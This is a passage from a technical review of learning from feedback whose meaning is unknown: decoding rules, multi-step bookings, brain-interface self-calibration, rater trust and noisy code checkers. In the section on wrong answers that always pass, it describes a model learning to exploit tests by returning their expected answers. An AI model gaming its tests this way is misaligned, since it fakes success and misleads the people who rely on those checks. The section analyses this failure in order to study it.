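A policy's decoded return can exceed its true return by at most this amount, and the best policy's decoded return can fall below its true return by at most the same amount. The chosen policy is therefore as close to the best as with the ramp, up to a constant factor, and the regret is again of order T^(2/3).

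We can get a slightly better bound for the midpoint step by applying Markov's inequality to the squared error instead. The share of affected uniform rounds is then at most of order L/(σ²N), which shrinks faster as the log grows. The main remaining error comes from comparing policies on N rounds and doesn't depend on σ. The regret is still of order T^(2/3), but σ now affects only a smaller term of order T^(1/3). A ramp that rose entirely inside the gap, with room on both sides, would have the same advantage. So for this algorithm, where the rule changes from 0 to 1 matters more than whether it changes gradually.

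The proof for the second algorithm relies on the ramp's gradual slope because the regression requires a stable target for every action, including the second-best. Suppose θ = 0.5 and α = 1, and the four actions are good with probabilities 0.5, 0.42, 0.04 and 0.04. The midpoint of the gap is 0.417, and the second action's posterior after approval is 0.42. If the predictor returns 0.41 instead, a step at the midpoint lowers that action's average decoded reward from 0.42 to 0, whereas the ramp lowers it only from about 0.02 to 0.

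This jump wouldn't mislead the learner, because the first action's decoded average stays at 0.5 unless its own estimate is off by more than 0.083. But the proof's extra assumption covers only the target that comes from exact posteriors. If we make the stronger assumption that the model class contains the right target for any predictor the learner might fit, the squared-error argument appears to extend to the second algorithm, with about √T rounds of exploration and regret of order √T. Zhang and colleagues prove no lower bound that rules out this improvement.

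### Handwritten digits

Zhang and colleagues compared the ramp with a step on the task described earlier, in which the learner names a digit and then receives an image of the next digit up or down. Each run had 60,000 rounds. The table gives averages over four random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets. The average reward covers the whole run and counts each exploration round as a reward of 0.1.

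| Algorithm | Decoding rule | Average reward during the run | Accuracy on new digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore, then exploit | Step | 0.614 (0.012) | 72.6% (1.5) |
| Explore, then exploit | Ramp | 0.638 (0.042) | 75.9% (4.9) |
| Inverse-gap weighting | Step | 0.718 (0.006) | 89.4% (4.0) |
| Inverse-gap weighting | Ramp | 0.740 (0.022) | 90.3% (3.7) |

Four seeds are too few to establish the clear margin that the paper reports for the ramp. The accuracy differences are 3.3 points (standard error about 2.6) and 0.9 points (standard error about 2.7). The strongest evidence for the ramp is the average reward under inverse-gap weighting, where the difference is about 1.9 standard errors.

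The test also doesn't reproduce the failure that motivated the ramp. Only one of ten answers is right, so the right answer's posterior after approval is 1, and a wrong answer's posterior after disapproval is 1/9 (about 0.11). The θ/α rule would put the step at 1, where any underestimate of the right answer's posterior would erase its reward. But Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold for both rules from a grid between about 0.33 and 0.65. A step in that range makes a mistake only if the estimate is at least 0.22 too high or 0.35 too low. The experiment therefore compared the ramp with a step already well away from both posteriors, so the similar results are unsurprising.

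The choice of algorithm mattered more than the choice of decoding rule. The first algorithm explored for 10,000 rounds and used the last 5,000 to select its policy. Random answers are right a tenth of the time, so only about 500 of those 5,000 rounds contained a reward. The second algorithm explored for 5,000 rounds and then kept learning from the other 55,000.

Neither algorithm followed the theory's exploration schedule. For this task, with α = θ = 1, the formula for N gives at least 27,000 rounds. The first algorithm would then have explored for more than 54,000 of its 60,000 rounds.

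### Chatbot answers with simulated users

Zhang and colleagues used the second algorithm in the earlier 2024 test with chatbot answers, in which one of five candidate answers is good. They took 20,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. A language model with 32 billion parameters wrote the good answer to each question, and one with 0.5 billion wrote the four bad ones. The larger model also played the user, writing a reply after it was given the question, one answer and whether the user was satisfied.

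The learner used the first 10,000 questions to train its action predictor and the other 10,000 to learn which answers to choose. Both components started from the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3. The paper plots the results without giving final figures. The average true reward rose during training, and the average decoded reward stayed below it, as the theory predicts. The experiment wasn't repeated with a step.

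The result shows that the method can run on ordinary sentences, but it is weak evidence that the method can work out an unknown code. Llama 3 already understood English praise and complaints, so it didn't have to infer from posterior probabilities whether "thanks, that's perfect" was positive or negative. The action predictor was also prompted to judge whether the feedback was consistent with the answer, and the policy was prompted to judge whether the answer was good.

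The simulated replies could also break the independence assumption. The simulator read the answer before replying, so it could complain about a specific mistake. Such a complaint would reveal which bad answer the learner had chosen and raise that answer's posterior towards 1. The decoder would then record the complaint as a reward. The decoded reward stayed below the true reward on average, which suggests this was uncommon, but the averages can't show how often it happened.

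The ramp's settings in this test don't follow the theory either. The theory requires α to be less than half the number of answers, but α was 2.5, exactly half, so with θ = 1 the formula for σ gives 0. Zhang and colleagues used σ = 0.1, so the ramp ran from 0.3 to 0.4. If the independence assumption holds, each bad answer has a posterior of 0.25 after disapproval, and overestimating it by just over 0.05 would give that answer some reward. Since only one answer in five was good, they could have set α to 1, which would have started the ramp at 0.625.

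### Feedback from real users

The later experiments by Zhang and colleagues, published in 2026, also used simulated reactions. In the data set they describe as real, the restaurant and film bookings come from existing collections of dialogues, but a language model wrote the users' feedback after being told whether the user was satisfied.

Researchers have trained language models on real users' messages, but their methods rely on the model's knowledge of language. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) has models decode the implicit feedback in people's messages, and reports that learning from this feedback worked in long deployments with human users. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* shows a model the user's follow-up message, then trains it towards the answer it would have given if it had seen that message first. Training this way on real conversations improved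 scores on standard alignment and instruction-following tests.

*WildReward* (2026) uses written rules to score users' reactions. "Okay, next question" counts as neutral, while a follow-up question that expresses interest or approval counts as positive. If a message is unclear, the labeller may judge the chatbot's answer instead.

Learning from feedback doesn't always help, even when its meaning is fairly clear. Liu and colleagues tested whether a model improves when it learns from what users' feedback asks for, as well as from whether the feedback is positive or negative. This helped on short questions written by people, but not on longer, more complex ones.

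## Can the assignment be recovered when feedback comes only at the end of several steps?

A booking assistant may ask several questions before it offers a table, and the customer may react only to the offer. The methods described so far assume one action followed by one reaction. Inverse kinematics infers rewards by predicting the learner's own action, and in 2026 Zhang and colleagues extended it to several actions followed by a single reaction.

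### Several actions, one reaction

When feedback comes only at the end, each interaction is an episode with a fixed number of steps, H. The learner observes a context x, which stays the same throughout the episode. At each step it also observes a state, its current position in the task, and takes an action. The action leads to the next state with some transition probability. The last action earns a latent reward of 0 or 1, whose average depends on the context, the final state and that action. Earlier actions affect the reward only by influencing which final state the learner reaches.

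The learner then observes the feedback y, which may depend on the context, the final state and the reward. Given those three, y must not depend on the last action or anything earlier. So each user can have their own code and can change it from one final state to another. As in the single-step version, anyone who knew the code could work out the reward exactly from the feedback.

How realistic this assumption is depends on what the state includes. A customer who has answered three pointless questions may grumble even at a correct booking. The assumption allows for this if the state includes the whole conversation, but not if it includes only the latest exchange.

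### When the last action makes no difference

Suppose the machine from the running example now has two steps. The learner first opens one of two menus, then picks one of the four actions on it. On the first menu, one action pleases the user with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. On the second menu, all four actions do the same thing, so each pleases the user with probability c.

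The learner can decode the reactions to the first menu because good outcomes there are rare and one action stands out. It can then count the approvals and find that the best action earns 0.6.

On the second menu, the user says one of ten words, each equally often, whichever action the learner takes. Here are two worlds that fit this behaviour:

| | Approving words on the second menu | c | Best action on the first menu earns | Better menu |
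|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 | First |
| Second world | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Second |

The log has the same distribution in both worlds, so more episodes or cleverer exploration can't help the learner tell them apart. A learner that always opens the first menu loses 0.3 per episode in the second world, and one that always opens the second menu loses 0.4 per episode in the first. Opening the first menu in four episodes out of seven minimizes the worst-case loss, which is then about 0.17 per episode in either world.

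Unlike the sign, c can have more than two candidate values. With ten equally common words, it could be any multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the learner has to know c in advance. This is true in their setting because the user's code can change between final states. If the ten words had the same meanings on both menus, the learner could work them out on the first menu and count the approving words on the second.

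A similar gap appears when a robot learns from demonstrations. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an expert chooses better actions more often, according to a standard formula. The learner can then infer from the demonstrations how the expert ranks the actions within each state, but not how good the state itself is. That value is missing for every state in their problem, but in IGL only for states where all actions are equally good, because elsewhere the learner can identify approvals and count them.

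### Supplying the missing value

Zhang and colleagues assume that the designer knows c and that it is the same in every state of this kind. They expect most of these states to be failures, to which a designer can assign a default value such as 0. One example is a chatbot giving a generic "I don't know".

Designers already set similar values. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a language model that can abandon an answer partway through and refuse or defer instead. Abandoning an answer earns a fixed reward, above 0 and at most 1, which designers adjust to control how often the model abandons answers. That reward reflects the designer's own view of what a refusal is worth. But if c is supposed to represent the user's satisfaction, a designer can get it wrong. For example, someone who asks an unanswerable question may be quite happy with "I don't know".

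A rough value is often good enough. In the two-menu example, the designer only needs to know whether c is above or below 0.6. Assuming c is 0 does no harm if it is actually 0.5, but reduces reward by 0.3 per episode if it is actually 0.9. Using a single value is a bigger problem when a task has several such states and some are much better than others, because the learner will treat them all as equally good.

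### Telling the two kinds of state apart

The paper calls a final state homogeneous if all its actions have the same expected reward c, and heterogeneous if it meets the single-step conditions (few actions are good, and one stands out). The learner isn't told which kind it has reached.

The learner first finds which final states it can reach, without using any feedback. For each final state, it plays a practice game in which reaching that state earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then finds a policy whose chance of reaching the state is within ε of the highest possible. The learner drops any state that it reaches in less than a fraction 4ε of test episodes. With high probability, no policy could reach a dropped state with probability greater than 6ε, so ignoring it has little effect.

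For each remaining state, the learner runs the policy that reaches it, picks the last action uniformly at random and records the reaction. It then fits a separate predictor of the last action for each state.

In a homogeneous state, no reaction moves any action's probability away from its prior of 1/K. In a heterogeneous state, every reaction moves the probability of at least one action by κ or more, where

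κ = (Kθ − α) / (K(K − α)).

As before, α is an upper limit on the sum of the actions' chances of being good, and θ is a lower limit on the best action's chance. On the first menu α is 0.9 and θ is 0.6, so κ is 1.5/12.4, or about 0.121:

| Menu and reaction | Posterior of the best action | Posterior of each other action | Largest distance from 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, approval | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.417 |
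| First, disapproval | 0.129 | 0.290 | 0.121 |
| Second, any word | 0.250 for every action | 0.250 | 0 |

Let d be the largest distance between any action's estimated posterior and 1/K. The decoded reward is

- c, if d is at most κ/2;
- the output of the single-step ramp, if d is at least κ;
- a weighted average of the two, if d is in between, with the weight on the ramp rising steadily from 0 to 1.

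The weighted average prevents a small estimation error from switching the learner abruptly between the two rules. For instance, if d is 0.09 and the ramp gives 0, the decoded reward is about half of c.

Even so, the combined rule is more sensitive to errors than the ramp. The paper's upper bound on the combined rule's slope is 4/κ plus the slope of the ramp. For the first menu, this bound is about 39, compared with about 6 for the ramp alone, so an error of 0.01 in the posteriors could change the decoded reward by up to 0.39 instead of 0.06.

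Some states belong to neither kind. If four actions please the user with probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the first is best, but not by enough for the guarantee to apply.

### Why the regret grows faster

The learner uses the decoded rewards to improve its policy, with an algorithm adapted from *Efficient Rate Optimal Regret for Adversarial Contextual MDPs Using Online Function Approximation* (Levy, Cohen and colleagues, 2023). Zhang and colleagues prove that the total regret over T episodes is of order T^(3/4), compared with T^(2/3) for a single step. The main sources of this regret are given below, leaving out constants and the numbers of states, actions and steps. N is the number of reactions that the learner collects in each final state.

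| Source of regret | Size |
|---|---|
| Learning to reach the final states | 1/ε² |
| Collecting N reactions in each | N/ε |
| Ignoring states that are hard to reach | T · ε |
| Decoding errors in the remaining episodes | T/√N |

The second term is N/ε because the learner may reach a state in only about a fraction ε of episodes, so it needs about 1/ε episodes for each reaction. With N = √T and ε = T^(−1/4), the last three terms are all of order T^(3/4), and the first is only √T.

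A single-step learner gets a usable reaction in every round. To halve its average loss, it needs eight times as many rounds, while the multi-step learner needs sixteen times as many episodes.

Delaying feedback until the end doesn't by itself cause this slower rate. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that receives one label per episode, "good" or "bad", and knows what it means. The label may depend on every step, through a logistic model. The paper proves a regret bound that grows only as the square root of the number of episodes. Levy and colleagues also obtained a square-root rate, for a learner that observes its rewards. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether T^(3/4) is the best possible rate when the learner has to decode its feedback.

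### A simulated task with three steps

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on a small simulated task with five actions and three steps. The learner starts in a good state. At each of the first two steps, one action keeps it there with probability 0.9, while any other action has a 0.9 probability of sending it to a bad state that it can't leave. At the last step, the right action in the good state earns a reward with probability 0.9, and each of the others does with probability 0.1. In the bad state, every action earns 0, so c = 0.

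The context has two values, which occur in 70% and 30% of episodes. Under one value, the learner observes the reward itself as a 0 or 1, and under the other it observes the opposite digit. The learner doesn't know which value reverses the digit.

The best policy has to succeed at all three steps, so it earns 0.9³ = 0.729. Uniformly random choice earns about 0.018. Over 40,000 episodes of policy learning, the average reward rose to around 0.70. Training the decoder beforehand took at least 20,000 more episodes. For each of the two final states, 5,000 were used to learn how to reach it and at least 5,000 to collect reactions there.

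The result shows that the learner can handle opposite codes and delayed feedback together, but it hardly tests whether the learner needs to know c. The best action in the good state earns 0.9, so any assumed value of c below 0.9 would have led to the same best policy. The code in each context was also the same in both final states, so a learner could have reused its decoder from the good state to work out that the bad state earns 0.

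### Restaurant and film bookings

The second test used about 3,700 booking requests. For each one, the learner chose one of three clarifying questions and then one of five bookings. The correct question and booking came from existing dialogues, and a language model wrote the wrong alternatives. Each wrong booking changed one detail, such as the cuisine or the showtime. The same model wrote the customer's answer to the question and the final feedback.

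The learner chose at random for the first 500 requests and used them to train its action predictor. It then learned a policy on the other 3,200, while the average reward rose to 0.95 out of 1.

Even the original dialogues were partly artificial. The restaurant requests came from *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Bordes, Boureau and Weston, 2016). Most of its tasks use simulated conversations, built from 43 sentence patterns for the user and 20 for the assistant. One task uses real conversations between people and a booking system, but its requests don't specify the number of diners, whereas the bookings in this test do. The film requests came from *Building a Conversational Agent Overnight with Dialogue Self-Play* (Shah, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2018). Two programs generated outlines of those conversations, and crowd workers reworded them.

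The machine-written alternatives may also have made the task easier. The correct booking always came from the original data and the wrong ones from the language model, so the policy could have learned to recognise differences in style as well as wrong details. The learner's language models could also already interpret praise and complaints in English, as in the earlier test with chatbot answers.

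### From the theory to real conversations

The booking test departed from the theory in two ways. The theory assumes a finite set of states that the learner can revisit, but in this test each state was an entire dialogue history. Learning a separate policy to reach each state was infeasible, so Zhang and colleagues skipped that step and relied on the 500 random requests.

The theory also assumes that transitions don't depend on the context. This suits a robot that does different tasks under the same laws of physics. But in the booking test, the context was the customer's request, and the customer's answers to questions depended on it. Levy and colleagues' algorithm allows context-dependent transitions but needs observed rewards. Zhang and colleagues leave handling such transitions without observed rewards to future work.

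The reward must also be binary and depend only on how the conversation ends. A booking for the right restaurant at the wrong time counts as a complete failure, and a correct booking gets the same reward whether the assistant asked one question or six.

The chatbot users that Liu and colleagues studied often reacted partway through a conversation. The method doesn't decode these reactions. Including them in the state would keep the information, but then almost every conversation would end in a state the learner had never reached.

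## What can settle the sign when no policy is known to be poor?

The methods so far fix the sign using something the designer knows about success rates, such as that random choice does badly or that few actions are good in each context. But a designer may have no such knowledge. With two actions, random choice often succeeds half the time, and an easygoing user may like most of what a machine does. The sign then has to come from another source, such as a few rounds with known rewards, a list of tasks the user might have in mind, a group of raters who share a goal, or an automatic checker.

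### A few trusted labels

Suppose the learner has a decoder that is perfect except that it may be reversed. Someone who knows what the user wanted looks at a few rounds and labels each action good or bad, getting 10% of the labels wrong. The learner keeps the decoder if it agrees with more than half the labels, and reverses it otherwise.

A correct decoder agrees with each label with probability 0.9, and a reversed one with probability 0.1. Both are 0.4 away from one half. For a 1% chance of error, Hoeffding's inequality therefore requires

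n ≥ ln(100) / (2 · 0.4²) ≈ 14.4,

so 15 labels are enough. This is a cautious figure. By the binomial distribution, five labels would do, and 15 reduce the chance of error to about 1 in 30,000. If the user's sounds are also wrong 10% of the time, as in the running example, the decoder and the labels agree 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 82% of the time, and Hoeffding's inequality requires 23 labels.

The calculation doesn't use the success rate of random choice, so it also applies to the two-action machine. But it can matter which rounds are labelled. Suppose the user chirps after 90% of good actions and 70% of bad ones, and a quarter of the labelled actions are good. The correct decoder reads a chirp as "good" and silence as "bad". Even if the labels are perfect, it agrees with them only 0.25 · 0.9 + 0.75 · 0.3 = 45% of the time, so the learner would reverse it.

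Labelling equal numbers of good and bad actions prevents this. Agreement with accurate labels is then ½ + Δψ/2, which is above one half exactly when the decoder slope is positive. This user's slope is 0.2, so the margin above one half is 0.1 and the learner needs 231 labels.

The number of labels needed multiplies when the code can vary. The table shows how many labels keep the chance of any wrong sign below 1%, again assuming that 10% of labels are wrong and that the decoders are perfect except for their signs.

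| What can have its own sign | Signs | Labels per sign | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one code for everyone) | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Each of four actions | 4 | 19 | 76 |
| Each of ten users | 10 | 22 | 220 |
| Each action for each of ten users | 40 | 26 | 1,040 |
| Each of 1,000 users | 1,000 | 36 | 36,000 |

A learner that knows how the signs relate to each other can avoid most of this labelling. In the earlier simulation with 100 users, the action predictor sorted them into two groups. If a learner knew that the two groups used opposite codes, a label from any user would help determine the same sign, and 15 labels could be enough for all 100 users.

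Calibrating a brain interface takes far more labels than this, because they also have to teach the decoder what an error potential looks like.

Labels fix the sign according to the labeller's standard, which may not be the user's. An expert might mark a chatbot's answer as bad because it is too simple, even though the user liked its simplicity. If this happened in most of the labelled rounds, the learner would reverse a correct decoder.

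### Labels that follow from the task

Sometimes the learner can work out what the labels mean because only certain tasks make sense. Suppose a machine moves left or right along a row of five cells. The user wants it to reach one of them, and makes one sound when it moves towards that cell and another when it moves away. The next table shows the labels four moves would get under each of three possible targets, and the sounds two different users would make. Both users chirp to approve, but the machine doesn't know this.

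| Move | If the target is cell 1 | If the target is cell 3 | If the target is cell 5 | User who wants cell 3 | User who wants cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 2 | Bad | Good | Good | Chirp | Chirp |
| Left from cell 2 | Good | Bad | Bad | Buzz | Buzz |
| Right from cell 4 | Bad | Bad | Good | Buzz | Chirp |
| Left from cell 4 | Good | Good | Bad | Chirp | Buzz |

When the user wants cell 3, only the labels for cell 3 give each sound a single meaning. Under the labels for cell 1 or cell 5, each sound follows one good move and one bad one. The machine can therefore infer both the target and what each sound means, even though random moves succeed half the time. Swapping the sounds' meanings would imply a user who likes every move away from cell 3, and no target on the list produces that preference.

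Feedback from the user who wants cell 5 is harder to interpret, because cell 1 is also a candidate goal and moving away from one end of the row is the same as moving towards the other. The labels for cell 5 fit the feedback perfectly if a chirp means "good", and those for cell 1 fit it perfectly if a chirp means "bad".

Grizou and collaborators first demonstrated this approach with a pick-and-place robot that had to find out which arrangement of cubes a user had in mind. *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) then applied it to brain signals. People watched a cursor on a grid of 25 cells and mentally judged each of its actions. The system knew neither the target cell nor what that person's brain signals meant. After each action, it did the following:

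1. For each of the 25 possible targets, it labelled every past action as correct or wrong.
2. Under each set of labels, it fitted one Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the brain signals labelled correct and another to those labelled wrong.
3. It measured how much the two distributions overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. A wrong target mixes the two kinds of signal, which increases the overlap.
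4. It multiplied that target's running score by 1 minus the overlap.
5. It divided the scores by their total, and accepted a target once its share reached 0.99.

Four people did five runs each, and the system found the right target in all 20. It took 85 actions on average, ranging from 47 to 157. At one action every three seconds, an average run lasted a little over four minutes. Ordinary calibration needs 300 to 600 labelled examples before the search for a target can start.

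### Breaking a tie between symmetric tasks

Grizou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate fully symmetric tasks, such as reaching the left or the right end of a row. *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* illustrates the problem with a T-shaped track, where the user wants the machine to reach one of the two ends of the crossbar. If the machine moves only along the crossbar, two opposite readings of the user's signals both fit. But the machine must first go up the stem to reach either end, so moving up is right and moving down is wrong whichever end the user wants. The user's reactions to those moves therefore reveal what each signal means.

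A row of cells has no stem, so Grizou and colleagues suggest adding a "stop" action that is correct only at the target. In the five-cell example, the machine should try stopping at a cell that is not a candidate target. Stopping at cell 3 is wrong whether the target is cell 1 or cell 5, so if the user buzzes, a buzz must mean "wrong". Stopping at cell 5 would not help, because the user would chirp, and the chirp could mean "right" if the target is cell 5 or "wrong" if it is cell 1.

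Another way to break the tie is to use knowledge of the signals themselves. Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, use the fact that the brain's response to an error has more power, on average, than its response to a correct action. The method multiplies each target's score by the average power of the signals labelled "wrong" under that target, divided by the average power of those labelled "correct". Like the use of a definitely negative signal in recommender systems, this assumes that something about disapproval is the same for every user.

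The machine also has to choose informative actions. In simulations with recorded brain signals from ten people, Grizou and colleagues found that a machine that always pursued the most likely target never identified one within 400 actions. Their own method instead favoured actions for which the expected brain signal differed between candidate targets.

The 2015 experiment gives a better idea of the error rate, because the system kept looking for new targets over 500 actions, or about 50 minutes. Eight people took part. The right-hand column comes from simulations in which the same recordings first trained an ordinary decoder with known labels.

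| | Self-calibrating system | Simulated ordinary calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled actions needed first | 0 | 202 |
| Actions before the first target | 165 | 306 |
| Correct targets reached | 6.88 | 3.97 |
| Wrong targets reached | 1.50 | 0.10 |

The self-calibrating system reached more correct targets, but about 18% of all the targets it reached were wrong, compared with 2–3% after calibration. For one participant, it reached four correct targets and three wrong ones. Iturrate and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including an unstable decoder early on and participants' confusion when the cursor moved to gather information instead of approaching the target.

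All these systems assume that the true task is among the candidates and that the user keeps to one code. The scores are relative, so one candidate could reach a 0.99 share even if the true task were missing. The user also has to stick to one target at a time, because switching halfway would mix signals from two tasks.

### Several raters with a common goal

When several people judge the same items, you can learn a good deal about each person's accuracy from how often they agree. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed the standard model for this in 1979. In their model, each item has a hidden true label, each rater has their own error rates, and raters make their mistakes independently given the true label. A computer can estimate the error rates and hidden labels together by alternately improving its guess at each.

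In a simple version, rater k gives the correct label with probability q_k, whether the item is good or bad. The rater's slope, defined like the decoder slope, is then 2q_k − 1. Raters who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time have slopes of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Two raters agree with probability ½ plus half the product of their slopes, so the first and second agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%.

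From those rates, we can calculate that the pairwise products of the slopes are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The square of the first rater's slope is therefore 0.48 · 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the slope is either 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, the others are 0.6 and 0.4, and if it is −0.8, they are −0.6 and −0.4. So even with no known answers, the agreement rates determine everything about the raters' accuracy except one sign.

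Reversing every hidden label and replacing each rater's accuracy q_k with 1 − q_k leaves the probability of every rating unchanged, so the ratings alone can't determine which label means "good". The usual solution is to assume that most raters are right more often than wrong.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, apply a similar idea to a machine that learns from comparisons. Raters watch two clips of its behaviour and say which is better. The method learns a reward R for each clip and a trust value α for each rater, with

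P(rater k prefers clip i to clip j) = σ(α_k · (R_i − R_j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose clip i is better by 1. A rater with a trust of 2 prefers it 88% of the time, one with a trust of 0 half the time, and one with a trust of −2 12% of the time. The last rater is as informative as the first, because the learner can reverse their answers. Ordinary methods that filter out bad ratings would discard this information.

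In a test with a simulated walking robot, two reliable raters and three who answered at random made 500 comparisons in all, and the robot scored 263. Replacing one of those three with a rater who consistently preferred the worse clip raised the score to 533. The advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons, and each score is an average of only five runs.

### How the majority picks the sign

The formula contains only the product of trust and reward difference, so flipping the sign of every reward and every trust fits the data equally well, as happened earlier with a person's reward and rationality. Hosseini and colleagues use the starting values in training to choose between the two solutions. Every clip starts with a reward of 0 and every rater with the same positive trust, so the first update to the rewards treats all raters alike and follows the majority. Raters who agree with the new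 rewards then gain trust, while the trust of those who consistently disagree falls below zero. Negative trust reverses their answers, which then support the majority too.

They tested this on simulated raters, counting a run as correct if the learned rewards correlated above 0.5 with the true ones. The table gives the share of correct runs out of 200.

| Raters | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
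|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one random | 100% | 18% |
| Three reliable, one contrary | 100% | 36% |
| One reliable, three contrary | 0% | 62.5% |

The starting point matters. The paper's explanation for the right-hand column is that large random rewards already favour an arbitrary direction before any rater gives feedback. An arbitrary direction would be right about half the time, so this doesn't fully explain success rates as low as 18%.

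The experiments covered all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and contrary raters in a group of ten. When rewards started at zero and reliable raters outnumbered contrary ones, about 99% of runs were correct. With equal numbers of each, close to half were correct.

The method also worked when a simulated robot arm learned from the comparisons. With three reliable raters and one contrary one, the arm succeeded about 85% of the time on a task called Sweep-Into, compared with 100% for a learner that observed the true rewards. The success rate stayed near zero with a method that gave all four raters equal weight.

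### When the majority is wrong

If contrary raters are in the majority, the method reverses the rewards and gives the one reliable rater negative trust, which is worse than ignoring everyone. More comparisons don't help, because they come from the same mixture of raters.

The basic training objective counts each comparison equally, so the majority is of comparisons rather than people. One contrary rater could outvote three reliable ones by supplying four times as many comparisons as each of them. In the tests with simulated preferences, every rater supplied the same number.

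A majority can also be wrong when every rater means well, because some questions mislead most people. If each rater independently has a 40% chance of answering such a question correctly, adding raters lowers the chance that the majority is right, from 35% with three raters to 25% with 11.

Raters may also disagree because they want different things. Suppose three people want a room warmer and one wants it cooler. The fourth person's answers are the opposite of the others', so the method gives that person negative trust and treats each of their requests for a cooler room as evidence for more heat. Hosseini and colleagues warn against this, saying that negative trust makes sense only if everyone shares an underlying objective.

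The chirp-and-buzz learner has a more basic difficulty because a chirp has no agreed meaning. A reliable rater uses the labels as agreed, for example by pressing the left button when the left clip is better. If seven users follow one code and three follow the opposite, the learner can find the two groups, but it can't call the seven reliable unless it already knows that most people chirp to approve.

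### A checker that is sometimes wrong

Some tasks have an automatic checker. For instance, when a language model writes a program, a set of tests can run it and give a reward of 1 if it passes. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The designer decides that a pass means "good", but tests can miss bugs or reject correct programs.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study what these mistakes do to training. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct programs that pass, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong programs that pass. The difference,

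J = TPR − FPR,

is the decoder slope of the checker. As with chirps, passing more tests means being right more often if J is positive, and being wrong more often if J is negative.

They worked out how this affects a common training method in which the model writes several programs for the same problem. The method compares each program's reward with the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, σ. In the simplest case there is one kind of correct program and one kind of wrong program. The probability p of writing a wrong one then changes at the rate

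−η · (J / σ) · p² · (1 − p)²,

where η sets the size of the training steps. Everything in this expression except J is positive. So the model improves if J is above 0, stalls if J is 0, and gets steadily worse if J is below 0.

A checker can be right more often than wrong and still have a negative J. Suppose 10% of a model's programs are correct, and the checker passes 5% of the correct programs and 6% of the wrong ones. It gives the right verdict 85% of the time, because it rejects nearly everything and most programs are wrong. But J is 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01, so training on its verdicts would slowly make the model worse.

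To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the test results at random to vary J. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong programs that pass | Correct programs that fail | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
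| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The sign of J determined the direction, as predicted. A J of −0.1 was enough to destroy nearly all of the model's ability. Part of that loss may have come from the length limit, because a worsening model can write answers that exceed it, and these automatically received a reward of 0.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 show that the kind of mistake also matters. Rad and colleagues link the difference to their results on the final stage of training, but those results predict the opposite order, with faster progress when no correct program fails. The early stage explains the difference better. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, σ is about 0.19 if the only mistakes are failing correct programs and about 0.44 if the only mistakes are passing wrong ones. The formula divides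 by σ, so learning starts about 2.3 times as fast in the first case.

The theory also predicts that any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy, and that noise only delays this. The experiment was too short to test that prediction.

### Wrong answers that always pass

The random flips in this experiment were equally likely for every wrong program, but real tests make more systematic mistakes, which a model can learn to exploit. Suppose one wrong program in 20 just returns the tests' expected answers and always passes, while the tests pass 10% of the other wrong programs and 90% of correct ones. The overall false-positive rate is 0.95 · 0.1 + 0.05 · 1 = 14.5%, so J is about 0.76, which looks safe.

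But programs that exploit the tests now earn the highest reward, because they pass 100% of the time, while correct programs pass 90% of the time. As training makes these exploits more common, the false-positive rate rises towards 100% and J falls towards −0.1. As Rad and colleagues note, J can change as the model does, so the formula gives only the current direction of learning. A designer who measured J only before training would miss the change in sign.

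### A checker for words

Written feedback needs a checker too, if the learner is to draw conclusions from it. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, study a learner that never observes its reward but receives comments in words. It considers a set of hypotheses, each a description of the problem that is detailed enough to determine the reward of every action. They make three assumptions:

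- the learner can work out the rewards that each hypothesis implies;
- it has a verifier that takes an action, a comment and a hypothesis, and returns 0 if they are consistent and a penalty if they aren't;
- on average, no other hypothesis gets a lower penalty than the true one.

In one of their examples, a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and the learner has to guess each toss. It guesses heads and receives the comment "match". The verifier rules out the hypothesis that the probability is 0, because a guess of heads couldn't match if the coin never landed heads.

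This conclusion depends on knowing what "match" means. If the word meant "miss", the coin would have landed tails, which is possible under all three hypotheses. The verifier therefore contains the sign. Making the user's code part of each hypothesis wouldn't remove the need to know the sign, because the original world and the mirror world would receive the same penalty after every round.

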